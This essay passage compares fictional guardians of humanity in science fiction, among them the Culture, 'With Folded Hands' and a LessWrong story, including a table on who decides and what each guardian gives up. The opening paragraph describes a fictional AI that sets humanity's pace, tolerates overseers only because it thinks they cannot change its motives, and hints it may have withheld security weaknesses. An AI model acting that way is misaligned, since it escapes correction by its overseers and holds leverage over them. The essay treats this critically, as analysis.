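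This resembles Yudkowsky's "eudaimonic rate", but here the AI sets the pace. The AI gives no date or condition for handing over decisions, so the promise would fail most of the checks on a delay. It tolerates human overseers, who intervene constantly and usually make things worse. But it believes they cannot seriously change its motives, so it gives up very little by tolerating them. It has warned them about dozens of weaknesses in their security, and it points out that they cannot know whether it has withheld others.

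Williamson and Clarke show their guardians from the outside, whereas here the reader, like the overseers, has only the AI's own account. The AI may be the patient parent it claims to be, but a keeper could give the same account.

### Comparing the guardians

| Story | Who grows | Who decides | Toward what | What the guardian gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture novels | Anyone who wants to, but few go far | Everyone votes, and the Minds carry out the results | Mostly a long human life | Reading minds, and Subliming for now |
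| "With Folded Hands" | Nobody | The humanoids | Safety | Nothing |
| *Childhood's End* | The children | The Overmind | Union with the Overmind | Little, since the Overlords are servants too |
| The Uplift novels | Animals | Their patrons | Intelligence, then independence | Control, after 100,000 years |
| "Catching Crumbs from the Table" | Some embryos | Their parents | A metahuman mind | Nothing |
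| The LessWrong story | Everyone, slowly | The AI sets the pace | Making real decisions | Nothing yet |

The test works best when someone asks to grow and the guardian stops her, as in Williamson's story. It works much worse when the guardian benefits from the growth, as the Overmind and Brin's patrons do. A character in either story would learn more by asking who benefits from the growth and whether anyone can refuse it.

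The test is inconclusive for the Culture and the LessWrong story until someone asks for more power. A Culture citizen could ask to become a Mind, and one of the narrator's "children" could ask to take over a particular decision by a particular date. The guardians' response to such a request would be better evidence than centuries of kindness.

No ordinary adults in these stories come to match their guardians' abilities while remaining recognizably themselves. This may reflect the limits of writers more than those of people. Another commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* suggested that Banks used Subliming to remove the most advanced civilizations because he had only a human brain to write them with. A novelist can describe a Mind as a puzzled human sees it, but a character who had grown into a Mind would have to think like one.
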